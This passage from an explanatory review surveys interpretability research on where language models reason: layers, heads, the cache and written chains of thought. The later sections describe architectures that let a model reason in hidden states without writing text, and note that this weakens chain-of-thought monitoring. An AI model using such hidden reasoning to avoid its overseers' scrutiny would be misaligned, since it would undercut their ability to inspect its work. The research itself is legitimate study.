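| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concluded that repetition helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more. The evidence for this is weak. Several of the score changes are only a few questions, and the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher than the two larger Qwen models, so the test may not measure reasoning well. The limit also conflicts with Ng's result at 72 billion parameters and with successful blocks that Panuganti cites in models with 24 and 32 billion.

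The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. On a separate reasoning test, repeating layers in Mistral-7B raised its score from 29.4% to 70.6%. These percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, so the test was probably very small.

The experiments also point to different layers to repeat. Panuganti's method picks one block in roughly the first quarter of the model and another at the very end, partly because it looks for a block where the large early changes settle down and one with unusually large changes. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) often improved performance by repeating the first attention layers once or twice. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) instead trained models to reuse one of six four-layer blocks, and the best candidates were usually layers 8–11 and 12–15, in the middle.

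A gain from repetition doesn't prove that the model reasons in that block. The second run may clean up information that other layers use. Repetition also helps only if the block can use its own output as input, so a block that is essential for reasoning but can't do this would show no gain.

### Whether late layers build on earlier results

In a deep model, late layers could combine the results of earlier ones into new results, or they could only refine the choice of the next token. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed these additions a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the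 next-token prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half.

Skipping a layer in the second half only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. This is partly unavoidable, because at later positions only the 20 layers above layer 60, for example, can use what it writes.

They then tested whether harder problems make more use of late layers. For this they calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens:

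d = Σ l eₗ / Σ eₗ

The score is the average layer number, with each layer l weighted by its effect eₗ. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (10 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 1) / 6, or about 16.7. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of hops in a question. Another test used a smaller model's stream to predict the stream of a 14-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did the same work in smaller steps.

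Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the layers mostly refines the next-token prediction. In the arithmetic experiment in Opus 4.5, 21, 42 and 49 appeared one after another in the last third of the model. The two findings may be compatible, because Opus used those numbers at the position where it had to answer, and the depth score counts only effects on later positions. The models may also differ, since a separate test of Llama 3.1 8B found no sign that later steps of a calculation used later layers.

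Training also affects how a model uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths, and these did use more layers for later steps. An earlier study, *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), found that deeper models handled new combinations of familiar parts better, though most of the benefit came from the first few layers.

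### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Tasks | Main method | Place named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Five, 4–14 billion parameters | Word patterns, school maths | Probes, removing layers and heads | Middle layers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five, 4–30 billion | Written deduction | Patching and removing heads | Early reading heads, middle and late decision heads |
| Ma and colleagues | Six, 3–9 billion | Eight types of short question | Classifier, suppressing heads | Middle layers for retrieval, later ones for maths |
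| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Written maths | Skipping layers | Late layers |
| Shao and Wu | Qwen2.5, 1.5–32 billion | Maths, science | Transplanting and training matrices | W_O in every layer |
| Ng | Qwen2-72B | Six benchmarks | Repeating layers | Seven middle layers |
| Panuganti | Nine, 0.5–14 billion | Maths, logic | Layer statistics, repeating layers | First quarter and last layers |
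| Csordás and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B | Maths, multi-hop questions | Skipping layers | First half for reusable results, second half for refining the output |

Studies disagree partly because they define reasoning differently. Recognising the ABBA pattern, choosing a rule and solving a competition problem are different tasks, and a model may use different layers for each. Shao and Wu instead asked which weights to change to make a model reason better. Even if the MLP layers do most of the computation, training could improve reasoning by changing what attention passes to them.

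Patching, unlike removal, can miss a component that applies the same step to both prompts, even if the model couldn't produce either answer without it.

Skipping a layer can also make it seem more important for reasoning than it is, because maths solutions are long. Suppose that skipping a layer causes a mistake at 2% of tokens and that any mistake ruins the answer. A multiple-choice answer of one token would be right 98% of the time, but a solution of 100 tokens would be right only 13% of the time. Csordás and colleagues note that other researchers had removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU performance, but its maths performance suffered. This could mean that maths needs more reasoning, or that longer solutions give the model more chances to make a mistake.

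Late layers are especially hard to judge because they turn results into words. If a model has already worked out that the answer is 49, skipping the layer that raises the score of "49" will still make it fail. Researchers could test for this by having the model copy "49" from the prompt. If skipping the layer disrupts copying just as much, the layer probably carries the result to the output rather than computing it. Li and colleagues skipped layers only on maths problems, so their experiment can't distinguish between these two roles.

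## Why is there no single place where reasoning happens?

When researchers say that a computation is located at some layer or head, they can mean three different things:

| Meaning | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable there | Train a probe on the activations and look for the first layer where it succeeds | The information is present |
| The model needs the component | Remove its output | The behaviour depends on it |
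| The component can bring the behaviour about | Transplant its output into a run on another prompt | Its output is enough to cause the behaviour there |

Studies differ on which layers and heads matter most for reasoning, partly because they use different tests, so their results don't necessarily contradict one another.

### Three tests of one attention head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied all three tests to attention heads in open models with 7–8 billion parameters. One of the tasks was adding and subtracting clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the five heads that mattered most for this task cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its normal value and did much less damage to other tasks. The most important of the five was L0H0, in the very first layer:

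| Test | Result for L0H0 | Is the operation located there? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Information about the task is readable | Yes |
| Removal | The model does worse, and restoring the head's normal output over the prompt repairs 82% of the damage | Yes |
| Transplant | Output from an addition prompt doesn't make the model add in a subtraction prompt | No |

The transplant made the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely, but it had a larger effect, a factor of about 3.8, when both prompts asked for the same operation. The head therefore seems to carry general information about its prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

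Quirke tried such transplants with eight heads or groups of heads that the models needed while reading the prompt. None carried an operation over, but this doesn't prove that no head can. In a separate test, Quirke took a vector known to represent a task and added it to Qwen's stream. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. So a transplant may fail because an explicit request is hard to override, even if the transplanted output represents the operation.

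### The argument against a single location

The case against a single location has four premises:

1. All components add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a result usually has many contributors.
2. If researchers remove one contributor, others often compensate.
3. The contributors change with the task and the prompt.
4. Reasoning is a sequence of operations, so it follows a path through the model.

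If these are true, no layer or head is the place where a model reasons.

Even if many components contribute to reasoning, one could still be the main contributor, and compensation by the others may only hide it. The argument therefore depends more on the claims that the contributors change and that reasoning takes several steps. These claims would still count against a single location even if each step happened in a precise place.

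### Many contributors to one answer

Even recalling a single fact can involve several mechanisms. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose summed outputs favour the correct answer.

For a simple illustration, suppose that one component responds to "Colosseum" and another to "country", and that they add these amounts to the scores of three words:

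| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Responds to "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Softmax over these words alone gives "Italy" a probability of 79%. Removing either component leaves "Italy" tied with one of the other words at 47% each. Neither component picks out Italy by itself, so it would be arbitrary to say that one of them recalls the fact.

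### Layers that compensate for each other

Removing a component seems like a good way to measure its importance, but the rest of the model can react. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared two quantities. The direct effect of removing a layer is the loss of what it adds to the answer's score, with everything else held fixed. The total effect also includes the reaction of later layers:

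total effect = direct effect + change in what later layers add

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lose an input that they might need. If a layer normally adds 10 to the score of the right answer, removing it has a direct effect of −10. If later layers then add 7 more than usual, the total effect is only −3. The results for the middle layers were close to this example, with later layers making up for about 70% of the loss.

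The reaction had two sources. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues replaced layer 18's attention output, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than usual. The second source was some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it.

It's unclear why models compensate for a missing layer, since they never lose one in normal use. Some training methods switch off parts of a network at random, which would reward having a backup, but this model wasn't trained that way. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks a component by accident. They also ask whether the component responsible for the answer is the one that normally produces it or the one that takes over. Ranking components only by the damage from removing them would underrate both. By this measure, the previous-token head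 L4H11 in GPT-2 small looked almost dispensable until Wang removed the other heads in its community.

Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine between neighbouring additions was about −0.2, so when two additions have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

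To check that the next layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the earlier layer's output. The stronger that output was, the more the next layer's output opposed it. When they removed the earlier layer's output, the next layer often added something in the same direction, which replaced part of what was missing.

The next layer's response cancelled some directions in a layer's output almost completely but strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features to the stream and the next layer removes those that don't fit. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions before the next layer keeps only millions. They haven't tested this explanation. If it's right, a probe could find a feature in the stream that the next layer is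 about to remove.

### Different tasks, different heads

In Qwen2.5-7B, the head that Quirke found most important for clock times, L0H0, was in the first layer, but the one for ordinary arithmetic, L23H12, was near the end of the model. L0H0 was needed while the model processed the prompt, but L23H12 was needed at the answer, so restoring it over the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage. In Mistral 7B, the top head for calculating with dates was in layer 25 and the top head for comparing numbers was in layer 8.

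These differences are partly a product of the method. Quirke ranked heads by how much more their removal harmed one task than any other, so a head that every task needs would have ranked low. The results show that tasks have some heads of their own, but they don't rule out a core of heads that all tasks share. Other evidence also suggests that the heads involved vary. In the experiments on written deduction, choosing a fact and choosing a rule relied on sets of heads that only partly overlapped, and Gong found that larger models seem to spread the N-back task over more heads.

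### Where a fact is and where to change it

The best-known attempt to find a precise location concerns facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It works like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that it no longer recognises the subject.
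3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one position, usually over a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the right answer's probability returns.

If p is the probability of the right answer, the effect of restoring an activation is

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the original run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring an activation raises the noisy run's probability to 0.4, the tracing effect is 0.399/0.922, or about 43%.

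On average, tracing pointed to the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. In *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, Meng described factual recall as a "sparse, localizable computation" in the MLP weights. To confirm the location, the researchers used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits in the middle layers carried over best to other wordings without affecting unrelated facts.

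*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) then tested this one fact at a time instead of comparing averages. The team traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, had answered correctly. Researchers usually edit layers 4–9 of this model, but many of the facts seemed to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Editing layer 6 worked anyway, with an average success score of 99%. Facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 were no easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and near zero at most others.

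They also calculated how well they could predict an edit's success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures exaggerate the failure of tracing a little, because ROME scored above 96% in every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

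Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". The residual stream makes this plausible, since an edit in one layer can outweigh what several other layers have written to the stream. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, since it measures where a run carries information about the answer, which may not be the best place to change that answer.

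### Looking up Michael Jordan's sport

Recall also takes several steps at different positions. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

1. At "Jordan", the stream comes to record both that the current token is "Jordan" and that the previous one was "Michael".
2. MLP layers use this combination to look up what the model knows about him, such as basketball and Chicago, and write it into the stream at "Jordan".
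3. At "of", the model retrieves the sport from the earlier position and outputs "basketball".

The lookup has to depend on the two names together. If each name contributed separately, a model that had learned that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball would predict that anyone called Michael Duncan does too. An MLP can avoid this with neurons like the toy one, which responded only when two entries were present. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how such lookups happen, neuron by neuron.

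When the model processes "Jordan", it has no access to the later mention of sport, so it looks up many facts in advance, most of which it may never use.

The model's recall of the sport is spread over several places. The weights of the MLP layers store the association, "basketball" first becomes readable at "Jordan", and the model turns it into an answer at "of". Interrupting the process at any of these points could prevent the right answer. Causal tracing highlights "Jordan", the last token of the subject, because the lookup happens there, but the model still has to bring the result to the end of the prompt.

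A chain of reasoning requires a longer path than a single fact does. In Opus 4.5, the results 21, 42 and 49 appeared in successive bands of layers as the model worked through a calculation. Calling any one of these bands the place where the model reasoned would leave out the other steps.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Probes are a popular way to look for where reasoning happens because they are easy to train, but they can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model works. For example, a probe may memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too. If it does, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about how the model works.

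Even a good probe may read information that later layers don't use. Suppose two separate entries in the stream record whether a sentence is a question, and later layers read only the second. If the first entry is less noisy, the probe will rely on it. The probe will almost always be right, but changing the first entry will have no effect on the model's output.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a gap in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during their training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a probe could read the property needed for each of several simple tasks almost perfectly in every model. Xun then pushed the stream along the direction that the probe used, and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer compared with the best wrong one. The results for the 48 combinations of model and training step were:

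| Effect of pushing along the probe's direction | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Not clearly different from pushing along random directions | 43 |
| Moved the model away from the right answer | 4 |
| Moved the model towards the right answer | 1 |

The only success, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. Pushing harder didn't help in the 43 cases without a clear effect. Two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more weakly.

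This is good evidence that the direction a probe finds can be useless for changing a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models don't use the information at all. They might read it along another direction, as in the example with two entries. The experiment could also have missed small effects, because random directions typically changed the score by about 0.03 in the two largest models, while the largest effect of the probe's direction in any model was 0.016. The property was probably easy to read from the wording of the prompts, since the probe worked at a stage when the largest model's own answers were barely better than guessing.

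Researchers can also remove the direction that a probe uses, but this has a similar weakness. In the example above, removing the first entry would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need information about whether the sentence is a question. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe finds the information elsewhere, the experiment hasn't tested whether the model needs it.

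### A precisely located operation

The strongest objection to the argument is that some operations have a precise location. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a clear example in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to continue strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

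The stream also contained information about depth, which is the number of brackets still open. In the example string, the depth goes from 1 to 3 and back to 0. A model could plausibly use this to find the match, but removing the depth directions did no harm on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention was another matter:

| Change | Drop in accuracy for distant pairs |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth directions from the stream | 0 percentage points |
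| Block attention to a random position | 1.4 percentage points |
| Block attention to the matching opening bracket | 96.7 percentage points |

Activation patching gave the same location. Sharma and colleagues copied activations from a correct run into a corrupted one at the closing bracket's position. Copying them from before the second layer's attention fixed no errors, while copying them from after it fixed every error. In this model, therefore, one head in one layer finds the matching bracket, and the experiments show that the model needs this step and that its result is enough to correct the errors.

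The same kind of model gave similar results when trained to match a verb to its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

Depth may still matter. When Sharma and colleagues changed the queries and keys instead of the stream, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second layer attends. So even this operation, which has a precise location, depends on information prepared elsewhere.

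The design of these models also makes a precise location more likely. Each layer has only one head, so no other head can share the work, and there is no third layer to compensate if the second one fails. The tasks depend on finding a single earlier token. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that combine several pieces of information might give a less clear-cut result.

Larger models also have some operations that can be located well. Copying in GPT-2 small, for example, depends largely on a few induction heads and two directions of the stream. If reasoning is simply a collection of such operations, it is reasonable to say that a particular model's reasoning on a particular problem happens wherever those operations do. But the list of operations would change with the problem, and a complete list for everything a model can reason about might include most of the model.

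Researchers can therefore make precise, well-supported claims about a particular operation, such as finding the matching bracket, or about how a model stores something, such as the order labels that link Bob to his beer. Claims about bands of layers are less precise but still useful, as long as they specify the task and the test. None of these claims supports a statement like "the model reasons in layer 20".

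To be the single place where reasoning happens, a component would have to be necessary for many kinds of reasoning, matter much less for everything else, and have a similar effect when transplanted into new problems. The J-space in Sonnet 4.5 comes closest, because several kinds of reasoning depend on it. But it spans more than half of the layers, and the model also needs it for translation and simple trivia. The J-space only holds intermediate results, which attention heads and MLP layers throughout that range compute.

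## How is reasoning spread across tokens and written text?

A model that writes out a solution runs one forward pass for each token. The residual stream of one pass doesn't carry over to the next, and only the KV cache and the text do. These two carry very different information, which is why models have to write out some of their reasoning.

### How many steps fit into one pass

Suppose looking up one fact takes four layers. A 36-layer model can then do at most nine lookups in a row before it has to produce a token. More heads and neurons would let it do more lookups in parallel, but not a longer chain of lookups in which each needs the previous result.

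Counting layers is a rough measure because designs differ in what a layer does. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead treats the model as a circuit of elementary operations, each taking at most two numbers, and measures the longest chain of operations from input to output. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

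Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the stream, and S is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up. For 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds less than 5% and doubling the length of the text adds about 1%.

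Larger models are therefore not much deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These figures are upper limits on how many arithmetic operations a model can do in sequence. They don't count reasoning steps, since even one lookup takes many operations.

Merrill, Sabharwal and other theorists have used circuits to study what transformers can compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a transformer of limited depth can't solve some kinds of problem without writing intermediate steps. Some of these results rest on assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The results also describe what happens as problems grow, so they don't establish the problem size at which a particular model will fail.

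Writing lifts the limit because each new token passes through all the layers again. If the 36-layer model writes down its result after every nine lookups, it can do 100 lookups in 12 passes. In general, a model with L layers can run a chain of up to T × L layers over T tokens.

### What the cache can pass on

The key-value cache can't return a result from a later layer to layer 1, because each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer stored at earlier positions. A result that first appears in layer 30 is therefore available to later positions only from layer 31 upwards. The cache doesn't store the last layer's output at all. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such information "depth-frozen".

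Each transfer of information between positions takes its own layer, so the longest chain in a 36-layer model is 36 layers long, whether the text has ten tokens or 100,000. Later positions can read more computed results from the cache, but they don't get more sequential steps.

When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the result, 49, appeared only in the last few layers. A later position that had to get 49 from the cache would have almost no layers left to use it. Once the model has written "49", the number enters through the embedding, so every layer can use it.

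### Seventeen bits

Only the sampled token returns to the model's first layer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as much.

Neither figure measures how much information the model uses. Interference keeps the stream from holding close to 65,536 separate yes-or-no facts. Most tokens also convey far less than 17 bits, because a token to which the model assigned probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A token with a 50% chance, for example, carries one bit.

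Many intermediate results fit into one or two tokens. The model can write "42" and read it back without the noise that builds up in the residual stream. It is harder to write down an unfinished state, such as three possible approaches to a proof and a rough idea of how promising each one is. Wang and colleagues point out that the model must either use tokens to describe such a state or compute it again at each position.

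### Before or during the written steps

A model could work out the answer while it reads the question and then write a chain of thought that leads to it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on problems such as finding A when A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C and C = 1 + 2. The models saw three solved examples and then wrote out every step, finding C = 3, then B = 5, then A = 6.

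The researchers trained separate probes for every layer and position to read the value of each variable. Since all values are single digits, there were ten possible answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes reached these accuracies:

| Variable | Calculations needed | Before the written steps | During the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

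Probe accuracy rose a few tokens before the digit appeared, so the model had computed it by then. This timing matters because a probe could score 100% by detecting a digit that the model has already written. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a two-step version of the task. Before the models wrote the steps, the best probes for the final answer were right 18–26% of the time.

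Kudo and colleagues then patched activations from one problem into another. Patching activations at the written steps often changed the final answer, while patching them at the problem statement had little effect. The models relied mostly on the latest statement of each fact. To write "B = 5", for example, Qwen2.5-7B used the "B = 2 + 3" it had just copied, and patching the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect. In models from other families, the problem statement weakly influenced this step.

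This is good evidence that the models use the written steps to solve these problems. It doesn't show that they need them, because the examples in the prompt taught them to write every step, so they didn't have to compute anything earlier. The result also may not apply to easier questions. Kudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Cox in which a probe predicted a model's final answer from its activations before the model wrote any reasoning. The probe worked for questions about sports, which a model can answer from knowledge, but had trouble with a logical deduction task.

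### Moving the work onto the page

If written steps replace some of a model's internal storage, the model should depend less on that storage when it writes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this result for Sonnet 4.5. Ablating the model's J-space lowered its GSM8K score far less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer the same problems directly. The paper concludes that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

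Part of the difference may come from the ablation, which spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens. A model that is about to write "42" as an intermediate step therefore keeps its vector for "42". If it has to answer directly, "42" is probably not among those ten tokens, so the ablation can remove its vector. Written steps also split a problem into pieces that each need only one calculation, and single calculations may depend less on the J-space.

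### How much models manage without writing

The most direct way to find out how much reasoning fits into one forward pass is to stop the model from writing out any reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model was told to give its final answer as the first token, and it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. A few of the 37 tests needed longer answers, such as a program.

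Astra answered all 1,000 questions on a lookup test correctly, including chains of ten hops. It got 77% of competition maths problems right, but only 31% of sudoku questions and 15% of questions on KenKen, a similar number puzzle. Because the lookup score was perfect, we don't know the maximum number of hops the model can manage.

A model can follow ten hops in fewer than ten rounds of attention if all the links are in its context. It can join neighbouring links in parallel, turning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" into "A leads to C". Each round doubles the length of the links, so four rounds are enough for ten hops. The number of hops therefore doesn't reliably show how much depth the model used.

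The paper also estimates Astra's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. It puts the horizon without written reasoning at probably 15–40 minutes, and notes that the UK AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using only maths. The paper's own figure depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail all of ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. These were added because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real tests, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve properly. For the tests with short answers, the imaginary tests lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes.

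On individual tests, the horizon ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another AI's actions. This spread makes a single figure hard to interpret. A task can take a person an hour because it has many sequential steps or because it involves a lot of reading and comparing, which a transformer can do in parallel.

### Filler tokens

Some models do better if meaningless tokens follow the question. The same authors added the numbers from 1 up to as many as 1,000 after each question and measured the change in Astra's accuracy, in percentage points:

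| Test | Accuracy without filler | 10 numbers | 100 numbers | 500 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Hashing | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Strategy questions with numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

Filler gives the model more positions at which to process the question, and higher layers can read the results from the cache. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't carry an intermediate result, and it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of layers. The gain in maths suggests that Astra was limited partly by its room for parallel work, perhaps for trying several approaches at once. But filler made the strategy answers worse. The lookup test doesn't show whether filler helps with long chains, because Astra already had a perfect score.

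### Sending the hidden state back to the bottom

Some designs get around the depth limit without writing text. Coconut, from 2024, feeds the final vector of one pass back in as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. The model can repeat this many times before it writes anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this multiplies the depth between written tokens by the number of these steps.

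A looped model instead runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. Ng repeated layers in a model that was already trained, whereas looped models are trained with the repetition. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* that OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, and that its researchers told critics they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. Looping may therefore help explain how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, but better training could also be responsible.

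The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps the written token and adds the hidden state to it. Write eₜ for the embedding of the newest token and hₜ₋₁ for the final vector of the pass that produced it. The next pass starts from

uₜ = (W_H hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ)

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token acts as a gate that sets how much of each entry gets through. If W_H hₜ₋₁ is (2, −1, 4) and the gate is (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), the next pass starts from (1.8, −0.1, 2). Generating a token takes less than 1% more computation than usual.

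Training is harder because each input depends on the output at the previous position, whereas an ordinary transformer learns from all positions of a text at once. Wang and colleagues approximate this dependence by running the whole text through the model several times. After each pass, they shift the final vectors one position to the right and combine them with the embeddings to form the next input. In their longer runs, on at least 100 billion tokens, they saved computation by training in the ordinary way for the first 75% of training. With at most two passes per text, the feedback became unstable over longer stretches. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this.

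They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the best of them had these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
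| HumanEval (programming) | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The first two columns of scores come from the same weights, so the difference between them is due to the feedback. It helped on all four tests, though by less than four points. Wang and colleagues say their models match or approach standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes also raised the computation for the model in the table to 1.5 times that of an ordinary run, so at that ratio the method mainly saves training text. It's unclear whether the gains would hold in much larger models.

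### How much reasoning would remain visible

Feedback doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of computation while a model writes. With 24 layers and 1,000 tokens, an ordinary transformer can already have a chain of 24,000 layers, but the chain has to pass through a written token after every 24. The designs differ in how far the model can go between those points:

| Design, with 24 layers | What returns to an earlier layer | Longest chain that avoids written text |
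|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The written token | 24 layers |
| Looped model, all layers run four times | The stream at the same position | 96 layers |
| Coconut, 100 hidden steps | The final vector | 2,400 layers |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1,000 tokens | The final vector and the written token | 24,000 layers |

Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies report this kind of figure, measured in elementary operations. Among open models that reason in text, they found none above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly. The measure has flaws. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long sequences of calculations that each take very little compute, and these sequences probably add little to its reasoning. The measure also doesn't capture whether people can understand the written text, so a model can have a low score and still write gibberish.

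A model may not use a long hidden chain even when one is possible. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the cache of a full-bandwidth model from its written text, using four maths solutions with an average length of 420 tokens. Three passes over the text reproduced the model's top choice for the next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes amount to 72 layers, so this model apparently made little use of hidden chains longer than that. However, it had never trained with more than three passes, and longer training might change this.

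Even so, the feedback seems to have let the models do some of their reasoning without writing it out. Before instruction training, one of the models often wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems with feedback than without. The effect was weaker after instruction training, perhaps because the example solutions came from models without feedback and taught the model to write out every step. Wang and colleagues warn that their design makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought.

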